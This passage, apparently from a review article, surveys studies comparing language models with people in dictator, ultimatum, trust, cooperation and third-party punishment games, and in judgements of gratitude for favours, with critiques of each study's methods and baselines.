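| Llama 3.1 8B | No significant difference | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Higher | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o | Higher, always $50 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | 0.030 |

Llama looks most like a group of people in both columns, but it failed the typicality test in two of the five decisions. GPT-4o passed in all five. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that more advanced models are better at behaving like humans. The result may reflect the test more than the models' abilities, because the test favours a model that makes one common human choice every time.

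Temperature doesn't explain the differences in spread. Each model ran at its default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o had the highest setting but chose $50 every time. Model size may matter more. Xie and colleagues tested models available in July 2024 and also found that smaller versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave more varied answers than larger ones.

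The three models that were generous as dictators were not generous in every role. Only Qwen offered more than people as proposer in the ultimatum game, and it contributed less than people to the public good. Human proposers offer close to half, so a model that always offered half would differ little from people in that role. When the researchers replaced the free choice with a list of 21 options, the answers changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

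Most of the flagship models that Xie and colleagues tested also gave $50 as dictator. In the ultimatum game, many of the answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered the other player $90 to $99. Xie and colleagues interpreted this as altruism, but the model may have swapped the amount to offer and the amount to keep, since keeping $99 and offering $1 is the textbook solution for selfish players.

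### Ten models and the option to take

A 2026 study in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*, by researchers at the Perm campus of Russia's Higher School of Economics, compared ten models from the United States, China and Russia. According to the Russian news site Rambler, people give 28 to 30% of the sum in the standard dictator game, and the models gave 41 to 68% more than that. The models therefore gave away roughly 40 to 50% of the sum.

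The researchers also ran a version in which the dictator could take money from the other player. The models took money 29% less often than people, and took smaller amounts when they did. At least some of the ten models responded to the new option, since a model that always answered "half" would never have taken anything.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama came closest to human behaviour. Qwen and a model that Rambler calls GPT-4-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini, were the most generous.

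Members of the same group tested newer models in a second study, *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"; Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026). They adapted a 1998 experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which the dictator divides $10, and generated 1,000 decisions with GPT-5, Grok-4, YandexGPT 5 Pro, GigaChat 2 Max and Qwen3-235B, using twenty participant profiles. The models gave $3.57 on average when the profile was male and $4.18 when it was female. In the human experiments, men gave $0.82 and women gave $1.60.

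With a male profile, the models gave more than four times as much as the men in the human baseline, who gave unusually little. The same gifts were only about a quarter larger than the 28.3% average in Engel's meta-analysis. The models gave more than people under either baseline, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on which baseline is used.

The ranking of the models also changed between the two Perm studies. Grok was among the models closest to people in the ten-model study, but Grok-4 was one of the two most generous in the gender study. Qwen went from being among the most generous to one of the two least generous, with Qwen3. Differences in versions and instructions may explain these changes, but either way, a developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will divide money.

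Some models don't fit the general pattern of generosity. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models in the dictator and ultimatum games and found four consistently more generous than people, two consistently less generous, and four whose generosity relative to people depended on the size of the stake. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has given almost nothing as dictator.

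The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025. There are no known dictator-game results for models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether they still give half.

### Predicting what people give

A charity that uses a model to plan an appeal needs a good estimate of how generous other people will be. Estimating this is a different task from choosing a gift, so the model doesn't need to be generous itself.

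In 2023, Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from each of their 108 human experiments. They asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country facing the same decision and estimate how many would make each choice. In one experiment with ten $1 bills, it estimated that 200 people would keep everything, 350 would split the money equally and 50 would give it all away.

In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4% of the sum. People had given 30.6%, so the prediction was almost 40% too high. GPT-4 overestimated giving in 74 of the games. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did worse, often misunderstanding the question or repeating the same errors.

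For 41 experiments, the researchers could also compare the predicted and actual distributions.

| Dictator's choice | GPT-4's prediction | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Give half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Give everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at these three amounts, but it got the sizes of the clusters wrong. It predicted too few equal splits, so it was not simply attributing its own choice of an equal split to everyone else. Its largest error was overestimating the number of people who give everything by 13 in every 100. That adds 13 percentage points to the predicted average, about as much as the whole overestimate.

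The predictions were also too high in the other versions of the game. With an option to take, GPT-4 predicted that dictators would give 0.176 on average, but people took 0.167. In the all-or-nothing games, it predicted that 36.8% of people would act altruistically when the verb was "boost" and 55% when it was "steal", but only 5% and 29% did. GPT-4 was better at predicting some of the effects of changing the game. It correctly predicted that fewer people give when they can also take, and that "steal" produces the most altruism.

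The same researchers, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, later turned their collection into a public test, which they describe in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They added GPT-4o and found that both it and GPT-4 underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism, which they call an "optimistic bias".

GPT-4 always split the money equally, but it predicted that only about one in six human dictators would. A model probably treats a question about 1,000 participants like a question about published research, but when asked to choose for itself, it may draw on what it has learned about how a good assistant behaves. A developer could therefore correct the model's predictions about people without changing how much it gives.

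Asking a model to act human doesn't reliably make its choices more human-like. Ma found in *Can Machines Think Like Humans* that merely assigning a human-like identity did not produce human-like behaviour in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues found that asking for "human-like" decisions generally made ultimatum offers more generous. The models may overestimate human generosity, or they may have interpreted "human-like" as a request to be kind.

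### Why models give so much

An equal split is consistent with several rules. Dodivers and Rafai distinguished three of them by multiplying the gift before the recipient received it. For example, if a dictator has $100 and gives *x*, the recipient gets *m* times *x*.

- A dictator who wants equal payoffs chooses *x* so that 100 − *x* = *mx*, which gives *x* = 100 / (1 + *m*).
- An altruistic dictator gives more when each dollar does more good. With equal weights in the curved formula that Mei and colleagues used, the best gift is *x* = 100*m* / (1 + *m*).
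- A dictator who chooses half because it is the obvious number gives $50 whatever *m* is. Economists call such a number a focal point.

The multipliers in this table are only illustrative.

| Rule | *m* = ½ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal payoffs | $67 | $50 | $25 |
| Altruism | $33 | $50 | $75 |
| Focal point | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The three rules produce the same gift only in the standard game, where the multiplier *m* is 1. When Dodivers and Rafai varied it, GPT-3.5's gifts fitted a focal point, so they rejected the earlier interpretation of fairness. GPT-4o's gifts fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. Two models can therefore both give $50 in the standard game but behave quite differently when the cost of helping changes.

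Wang and colleagues also varied the value of giving, but they did so to test whether a model's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player, and the points were worth different amounts to the two of them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek 0.999, while averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. These scores don't show that the models were weighing the payoffs. A player who gave away 50 points in every round, whatever they were worth, would score 1, because constant shares are consistent with a standard utility function.

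Even if we know which rule fits a model's gifts, we don't know how the model came to follow it. One plausible source is its training text, which may praise fairness more often than it describes people quietly keeping the money. According to the Rambler article, larger gifts in the ten-model study went with words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", and smaller gifts with "rationality". This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the model may use those words only to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

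Another possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters may like answers that sound kind. Capraro and colleagues suggested that both this training and the original training text might explain GPT-4's optimistic predictions, but said the mechanism was hard to establish because chatbots are black boxes. A researcher could separate the two by giving the dictator game to the same model before and after feedback training, but none of these studies reports such a comparison. Wang and colleagues used versions of Llama and Qwen that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Qwen gave more than people and Llama didn't, so such tuning does not always produce unusually large gifts.

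Familiarity with the game could also matter, because economists have written about it for decades and an equal split is the obvious fair answer. GPT-3.5 tended to give half even when the multiplier changed, which fits this explanation. But a model that copied the published results would give closer to 28%. GPT-4 also did not seem to have memorized the particular experiments, since Capraro and colleagues found that its predictions were no more accurate for heavily cited articles, or for those published before 2021, when its training data ended.

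Finally, a model has no money to lose. Parshakov, who led the ten-model project, goes further in the Russian newspaper article *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (Российская газета, 2026), saying that models have no preferences, emotions or motivation of their own, so their "altruism" is not the human kind. Whether or not he is right, imaginary money alone doesn't lead people to give half. Many of the MobLab players were also unpaid, and on average they gave about a quarter.

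Researchers usually measure the effect of money on people by running the same game with and without payment. With a model, they can only describe a payment. Wang and colleagues found no substantial effect of such hypothetical incentives on the consistency of the models' choices, but they did not test whether the incentives changed how much the models gave.

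## Trust, repayment and offers that can be refused

When the other player can return money or refuse an offer, a generous choice may come from kindness or from a calculation about what that player will do next. Giving the same model a dictator game helps to separate these motives, as it does with people. A player who is only kind will give about the same amount as dictator and as proposer in an ultimatum game. A player who only calculates will give nothing as dictator and, as proposer, will offer the least that the responder will probably accept. A player with both motives will offer more as proposer than they give as dictator. No mixture of the two motives should make the offer smaller than the gift, because the possibility of refusal is another reason to be generous. The same reasoning applies to the trust game, where possible repayment is another reason to send money.

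### Trust and the chance of repayment

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, made this comparison with GPT-4 and several older or smaller models. (A different Xie compared chatbots from five companies.) The investor had $10 and played both the usual trust game and a version identical except that the receiver couldn't send anything back. The researchers had each model answer as 53 invented people with names, jobs and backgrounds, and took the human results from a 2004 experiment by Cox.

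| Investor | Sent when the receiver could repay | Sent when the receiver could not | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

When the receiver couldn't repay, people sent 40% less than they did in the trust game, but GPT-4 sent only 9% less. Judged by the trust game alone, GPT-4 would look like a slightly trusting person. Xie, Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates repayment as people do, because its difference was statistically significant and in the same direction. But the small difference suggests that most of what GPT-4 sent was a gift, or perhaps an attempt to increase the total, since the money sent was tripled. Llama 2 13B, a smaller model from Meta, didn't send more when the receiver could repay.

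In another comparison, the player chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on a lottery, 29% of people took the chance, and when it depended on whether another person would repay their trust, 54% did. For GPT-4, the figures were 21% and 72%. Across the two comparisons, GPT-4 responded less than people to the possibility of repayment and more to the presence of a person. Both results would fit a model that treats trusting people as good in itself.

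GPT-4 did respond to risk much as people do. In a third game, each player got $10 if the investor didn't trust the other player. If the investor did, each got $15 when the other player honoured that trust, but the investor got $8 and the other player $22 when they didn't. An investor who cares only about average earnings should trust when the probability *p* of an honest partner satisfies

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 10

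which means *p* above 2/7, or about 29%. GPT-4 trusted more often as *p* rose, and its choices followed the human pattern more closely than those of the other models. Vicuna 13B, a small open model, hardly responded to the probability at all.

The evidence from repeated play is weaker. Xie, Chen and colleagues ran 16 pairs of GPT-4 players and looked for three patterns from human games: receivers usually return more than the investor sent, the share they return is stable, and the amounts don't fluctuate much. Each pattern appeared in 87.5% to 100% of the pairs. But a program that sent $5 and returned half of the tripled money in every round would show all three without adjusting to its partner's behavior.

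Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested whether models change their behaviour when their partner does. They used the public chat pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. The investor and the receiver each started with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the amount sent was tripled. The players played together either once or for six rounds. The human data came from 82 women who had played the same games in an experiment on testosterone.

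| Player | Sent, single round | Returned, single round | Sent, first of six rounds | Returned, first of six rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | about 50% | 17% | over 60% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about 50% | 32% | about 50% | 51% |
| Bard | about 50% | about 27% | about 50% | about 17% |
| Claude | about 50% | 23% | over 60% | 21% |

In a single round, the models sent about as much as people but returned more. Mei and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-4. When people expected five more rounds with the same partner, they returned twice as large a share, presumably to encourage further investment. ChatGPT-4 also returned a larger share, but Bard returned a smaller one and Claude's barely changed.

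The returned shares look low because they are shares of everything the receiver holds, including the 12 starting points. When the investor sends 8 points, the receiver holds 36, so the investor breaks even if the receiver returns 22%. At the human rate of 17%, the investor gets back about 6 points and loses about 2. At ChatGPT-4's rate, the investor gets back between 11 and 12 points.

These women were also less generous than most receivers, since their 6 points were only a quarter of the tripled investment. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), which tested 20 models as receivers, uses a human average of 37.2%. Claude's 23% is roughly 35% of the tripled amount, so Claude was more generous than the 82 women but close to the broader human average.

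The broader baseline has a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. Both the baseline and its standard deviation seem to come from Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments. If so, the standard deviation probably measures how much the averages differ between experiments. Individuals vary far more, with a standard deviation of about 26 points among the MobLab receivers. A model whose answers had a standard deviation of 11.4 points would be much more uniform than a group of people.

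Ou and colleagues also measured how players reacted to each other over the six rounds. When a human receiver returned a share 10 percentage points higher, the investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. When a human investor sent 10 points more, the receiver returned about 3 points more. Ou and colleagues call these figures correlations, but one is 1.43, so they must be slopes. ChatGPT-4 barely reacted in either role. Claude, as investor, sent about 2 points less after a repayment that was 10 points higher. In a variant where a die could end the game early, some of the models' reactions disappeared or changed sign, so Ou and colleagues judged the occasional signs of adaptation to be random.

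Their procedure may have contributed to this. Each request had a model play against itself, 30 times in the single-round game or five times in the longer one. The model probably wrote both players' moves in one answer, so it never had to wait for a partner's move before choosing its own. Models, particularly newer ones, might adapt more when playing against a separate player.

### Offers to someone who can refuse

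Polachek and colleagues compared giving and offering directly. They took the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum experiment in Indian villages, adapted them for a dictator game, and gave both versions to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They used the villagers' four stakes and added one of 200,000 rupees. They also told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. They ran each combination of game, stake and wealth 150 times, for a total of 3,000 queries per model, between February 2025 and January 2026.

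The table averages results across the four stakes that people also faced. The human data cover only the ultimatum game, so they can't show how much the villagers would have given in a dictator game.

| Player | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 29% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
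| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| People | – | 17% |

Two of the names are doubtful. The identifiers in the appendix suggest that "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5 and that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5.

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, though GPT-3.5 did not at the largest stake. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to pure calculation, since it almost always gave nothing as dictator. Opus 4.1 gave very little unless the other player could refuse. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a fair amount as dictators and more as proposers, as a player with both motives would.

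GPT-4's behavior is harder to explain. It gave away half in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, and less than a quarter in the ultimatum game, where a rejected offer would leave it with nothing. Polachek and colleagues inferred that models like this don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game. They may be right, but the instructions could also explain the result. Both versions recommend giving as little as possible, but only the ultimatum version includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. That argument alone could lead a model to offer less. The dictator version was also a lightly edited copy of the ultimatum version that still called the dictator a "proposer" and, in one place, the recipient a "responder".

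Neither kindness nor self-interest explains why Sonnet 4.5 gave a smaller share at 2,000 rupees than at other stakes. As dictator, it gave exactly half in all 300 runs at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% in all 300 runs at 2,000.

Polachek and colleagues give three different accounts of how the models' offers compare with people's. In the abstract, they say four models offered consistently more, two consistently less, and four were mixed. In the results, they say seven offered significantly more on average. In their summary table, five offered more, two about the same and three less. The seven in the results include Kimi K1.5, although its average offer was 6% and the villagers' was 19%.

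The offers at each stake support the abstract. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers at all four stakes, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at all four. The villagers' average is higher in the study (19%) than in the table above (17%) because nearly half of their offers were at the smallest stake, where they were most generous.

Andersen and colleagues' instructions encouraged low offers. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, which is far from what the villagers offered but close to the roughly 40% that proposers usually offer. The wording may have influenced the villagers but had little effect on GPT-5.1. To find out, researchers would have to give both the villagers and GPT-5.1 neutral instructions as well.

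Some villagers had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, and this made no significant difference to their offers. But nine of the ten models offered less when Polachek and colleagues told them that they had 493 rupees than when they had none, which would be odd in a person. The estimated reduction was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The exception, Gemini 1.5 Pro, offered 1 point more.

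For some models, though, the contrast with people is weaker than it sounds. With about 3,000 answers per model, even the reductions of 1.3 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for DeepSeek-R1 are statistically significant, but the 458 human offers are too few to rule out an effect that small in people.

### Fear of refusal as a stated reason

Polachek and colleagues reproduce two examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, both from ultimatum games with 20 rupees to divide. In both, the model wrote that people often refuse offers below about 20% and discussed how little would be safe to offer. Its offers fit this reasoning, since it gave something when the other player could refuse and almost nothing when they couldn't.

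Much of the reasoning in the second example, however, is a calculation about which answer the user expects. The instructions called for a human response but also recommended the smallest possible offer, and the reasoning goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees before settling on 5. Both examples are also atypical of DeepSeek-R1's offers, because they end at 5 rupees, or 25%, while the model offered only 6% on average at this stake.

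Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to explain their choices in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Unlike Polachek and colleagues, they didn't ask the models to respond as humans. They also asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

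| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

When the models offered more than half, a pattern Araujo and Uhlig call the "altruistic mode", they mostly explained the offer as a way to avoid refusal. They wrote that a larger share would make the other player more likely to accept, and when they mentioned fairness it was usually for the same purpose. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to improve the person's chance of ending up with something. Araujo and Uhlig go further in the abstract of their revised version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), writing that "these altruistic offers actually reflect acceptance risk".

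Avoiding refusal is a poor reason to offer $9 of the $10 if the aim is to make money. Even if the other player is certain to accept, the proposer gets only $1. An equal split pays the proposer $5 if accepted, so it earns more on average when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. People accept equal splits about 92% of the time in Mei and colleagues' data, and the minimum offer Mistral would accept as responder averaged less than half. Either Mistral was maximizing the chance of agreement with little regard for its own payoff, or its explanation doesn't describe how it arrived at the offer.

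Araujo and Uhlig warn in their original paper that the explanations don't reliably show that a coherent calculation produced the offer. Some explanations contained mistakes, such as calling a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. A proposer who wants money would lower a very generous offer if the responder would accept less.

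They also estimated how much money the models gave up as proposers, assuming that people accept any offer of at least 25% and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the model's own average minimum. The estimated losses were large. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against another AI, gave up 96% of what it could have earned. Under the assumption about people, an equal split counts as losing a third of the possible earnings, but it may well be the best offer in practice, since half of the MobLab responders wanted at least 40%.

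Some of the losses came from low offers. The 32B DeepSeek model advised a person facing an AI to offer about 10% at every stake. As an AI responder to a human proposer, the same model set a minimum of about 13% to 27%, depending on the stake. By Araujo and Uhlig's method, it would have refused its own offer, so they recorded a loss of 100%.

Xie, Chen and colleagues relied on written reasoning even more heavily. They asked models to write down their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount, and argued that if this reasoning explained the amount, the model hadn't picked it at random. One GPT-4 character wrote that it believed in human goodness and sent $10, while another wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. These explanations fit the amounts, but a fluent writer can write one to fit any amount. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of models in a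 repeated public goods game, objects that written reasoning is not a reliable guide to behaviour, though it cites earlier research for this rather than testing it.

A better test of the explanation is to remove the other player's power to refuse. A model that offers a lot to avoid refusal should then give less. DeepSeek-R1 passed this test in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 would have failed it, since it gave twice as much as dictator as it offered as proposer. Araujo and Uhlig didn't run a dictator game, so it's unknown whether Mistral and Llama 3.2 would still have given away more than half if the other player couldn't refuse.

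### When averages match and responses don't

Llama 3.3 offered 44.1% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the same share as the MobLab proposers, who offered $44.10 out of $100. But Llama's average combines two very different kinds of answer, neither of which resembles what people usually offer. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

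In Polachek and colleagues' summary table, Opus 4.1's average offer is the "same" as people's and GPT-4's is "similar", but the offers at each stake look quite different.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 rupees | 2,000 rupees | 20,000 rupees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% |

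People offered a smaller share as the stake grew. Opus 4.1's offers showed no steady trend, and GPT-4's were higher at the two large stakes than at the two small ones. A model can therefore match the human average without responding to conditions as people do. Anyone who used GPT-4 to predict the effect of raising the stakes would have got the direction wrong.

GPT-5.1 offered far more than the villagers did, but its offers also fell as the stake rose, by 8 percentage points compared with 12 for the villagers. Polachek and colleagues don't count this as a steady decline because the model's offers rose again at 200,000 rupees, a stake that no villager faced.

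Language models sometimes closely match how human players respond. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played in 2014. Two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got *S* points and the other got *T*. The original experimenters created 121 games by varying *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting always earned more points, and in others cooperating always earned more.

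The last column below is the square root of the average squared difference between a player's cooperation rate and people's across all 121 games.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.8% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 0.70 | 30 points |
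| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama followed the human pattern most closely. Qwen was closer to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93, and Mistral was close to neither. Averages alone would be misleading here too, because the equilibrium prediction has the average closest to people's but the largest typical gap. It predicts full cooperation in many games and none in many others. Llama and Qwen miss the human average by about the same amount in opposite directions, but Llama is much better at matching which games people cooperate in.

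Llama needed extensive prompting and filtering to do this. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues only asked it to choose an option, its choices were nearly random. They then rewrote the instructions, asked for step-by-step comparisons of the payoffs, and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic, though they did not filter the festival visitors' choices for logic. They also told the models that only their own points mattered, because the models had been treating the games as contests. In the original analysis, 30% of the visitors also behaved as if they wanted to beat the other player.

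Llama's match with human answers depends on the prompts, but it is probably more than a product of them. The researchers chose prompts mainly by whether models cooperated in games where cooperation was the only sensible choice, not by how well the answers matched people's across all 121 games. They also applied the same final procedure to Mistral, which stayed far from the human pattern.

The match is also between group averages. An 18-point gap is not small, although some of it is chance, since Llama played each game only 20 times. The visitors differed from one another in consistent ways. For example, about 17% cooperated in nearly every game. Llama's cooperation rates don't show whether its answers divide into similar types.

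Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had Llama play 320 games with payoffs outside the original range, and preregistered a plan for testing people on the same games. A match between Llama's choices and people's in these games would be stronger evidence, because Llama can't have memorised human results that haven't been collected yet.

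## Helping scenarios and paying to punish unfairness

Most everyday help doesn't involve dividing money. People share an umbrella or wake a roommate who has overslept, and the helper and the recipient may disagree about how much thanks the favour deserves. Chen and colleagues gave their 24 stories about such favours to both the 48 Chinese students and 12 language models.

### Judging a favour from both sides

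In one story, it starts to pour after class and you have no umbrella. In the basic version, you ask the student at the next desk to share theirs, and they agree. In another, they offer before you ask. In a third, you are also in a hurry to get back to your dormitory, and in the last, you weren't planning to leave anyway. Each version has a counterpart in which you are the student with the umbrella.

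The models were a flagship and a lighter model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. They included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and are newer than most models tested in the money games. Each model rated each of the 192 texts 30 times, in Chinese, with extended reasoning switched off.

Eleven of the 12 models responded to need more strongly than the students did. On a five-point scale, the models' gratitude ratings were between 1.159 and 1.825 points higher for a pressing need than for none, compared with 1.325 points for the students. Models often exaggerate human responses. Chen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 scenario experiments in which three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but with larger effects than people had shown. The gratitude comparison doesn't isolate need, because the recipient asks for help in the pressing version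 of the umbrella story but not in the unneeded one.

The models' ratings depended much less on whether they took the helper's or the recipient's perspective. The table shows how much higher each rating was from the recipient's perspective than from the helper's.

| Question | Students | Range across the 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How willing was the helper? | 0.243 | −0.177 to 0.120 |
| How much did the recipient need help? | 0.259 | −0.088 to 0.377 |
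| How difficult was it to help? | 0.540 | 0.068 to 0.247 |
| How grateful was the recipient? | 0.756 | 0.047 to 0.727 |

Only the last two differences, in difficulty and gratitude, are clearly above zero for the students. All 12 models showed a credibly smaller difference in difficulty than the students did, meaning that the 95% interval for the shortfall excluded zero. All except ByteDance's Doubao-2.1-Pro, at 0.727, also showed a credibly smaller difference in gratitude. DeepSeek's lighter model gave almost the same gratitude ratings from both sides.

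When Chen and colleagues told the models to answer as Chinese university students, the gap in gratitude grew by 0.10 on average, compared with an average shortfall of 0.44, so the lack of an assigned identity could explain only part of the shortfall. Translating the stories into English widened the gap for five of the six models from Chinese companies, but not to the human level. The gap averaged 0.402 for flagship models and 0.220 for lighter ones, which suggests a difference, but 12 models are too few to establish one.

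The human figure is imprecise because it compares two groups of only 24 students. Its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.09, and every model except Doubao-2.1-Pro falls below that range. All the students were Chinese, and Chen and colleagues note that modesty about one's own contribution is rewarded in that setting, so the size of the gap might differ elsewhere.

### Is the gratitude gap worth having?

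Chen and colleagues conclude that the models understand the situation but don't answer as a participant in it would. This is a serious fault in a simulated participant, but not obviously one in an assistant. Both groups of students rated how grateful the recipient felt. Those on the recipient's side averaged 4.16 and those on the helper's side 3.41, so at least one group was wrong. A judge who always knew how grateful recipients were would give the same rating from either side.

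Someone deciding whether to offer a favour would probably get better advice from that judge than from a typical helper. Helpers underestimated gratitude most when the help turned out to be unneeded. They expected 2.41, but recipients reported 3.38. People also underestimate how willing others are to help them, so a model that copied both errors might discourage people from asking for help and from offering it.

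The recipients' ratings may not be accurate either. Chen and colleagues favour an explanation proposed by the organisational researcher Flynn in 2006, that good manners require givers to play down what they did and receivers to play up their thanks. If he is right, politeness accounts for part of the 4.16. A small gap between a model's ratings as helper and as recipient also doesn't show that they are correct, because the model could give the helpers' low figure in both roles.

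An assistant needs to know that the gap exists. If two flatmates are arguing about who owes whom a favour, each may sincerely remember a different balance, and good advice would allow for that. But a model can predict a bias without sharing it. Chen and colleagues addressed each model as the helper or the recipient and checked whether its own ratings moved. They didn't ask the models to predict what helpers and recipients would each say, although that prediction is closer to an adviser's job.

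These are also only judgements about help, and a model that rated need perfectly might still do nothing about it.

### Paying to punish unfairness

Helping someone can also mean taking their side against a person who treated them badly. In the third-party punishment game, an observer sees one player divide money unfairly with another and can pay to penalise the offender. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,159 adults in this game with 4,068 simulated participants built from four language models.

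The game has 60 rounds. In each one, an allocator splits 30 points with a receiver and keeps between 15 and 20 of them. An observer has 10 points and sees a price for punishment, from 0 to 9 points. If the observer pays, the allocator loses everything and the receiver's points stay the same. Suppose the allocator keeps 20 points and punishment costs 4. If the observer does nothing, the three players have 40 points between them. If the observer punishes, the allocator has 0, the receiver 10 and the observer 6, so the total falls by 24 points to 16.

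The argument for calling this altruistic is that people who expect punishment treat others more fairly, so the punisher pays for a benefit that goes mainly to strangers. Observers in this experiment couldn't benefit later from punishing, because every round had a new and unrelated pair of players. In ordinary life, a punisher may also gain a reputation for being fair. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice*, a 2026 article in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, mentions in its abstract a long debate about whether such punishment is strategic or comes from a moral commitment.

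The label fits this version of the game only loosely. The researchers had fixed the allocations in advance, so no allocator could learn from being punished, and punishment was free in one round out of ten.

Wu and colleagues matched each of the 1,017 adults in their main study with four counterparts, one each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each counterpart's instructions included that adult's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

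People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models punished a 16 to 14 division almost as severely as a 20 to 10 division, and most of them responded less to the price than people did. GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were the most price-sensitive of the four models, but less so than people.

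### The role of emotion

The players also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, from −100 to 100, after seeing the division and again after choosing. People who felt worse were only slightly more likely to punish, with a correlation of −0.19 after allowing for the price. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1.

To test whether rating their feelings affected players' choices, Wu and colleagues ran the game again without the ratings. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings, and in three of the four models the effect was larger than in people. People also punished more after rating their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so for them the effect didn't come simply from answering an extra question.

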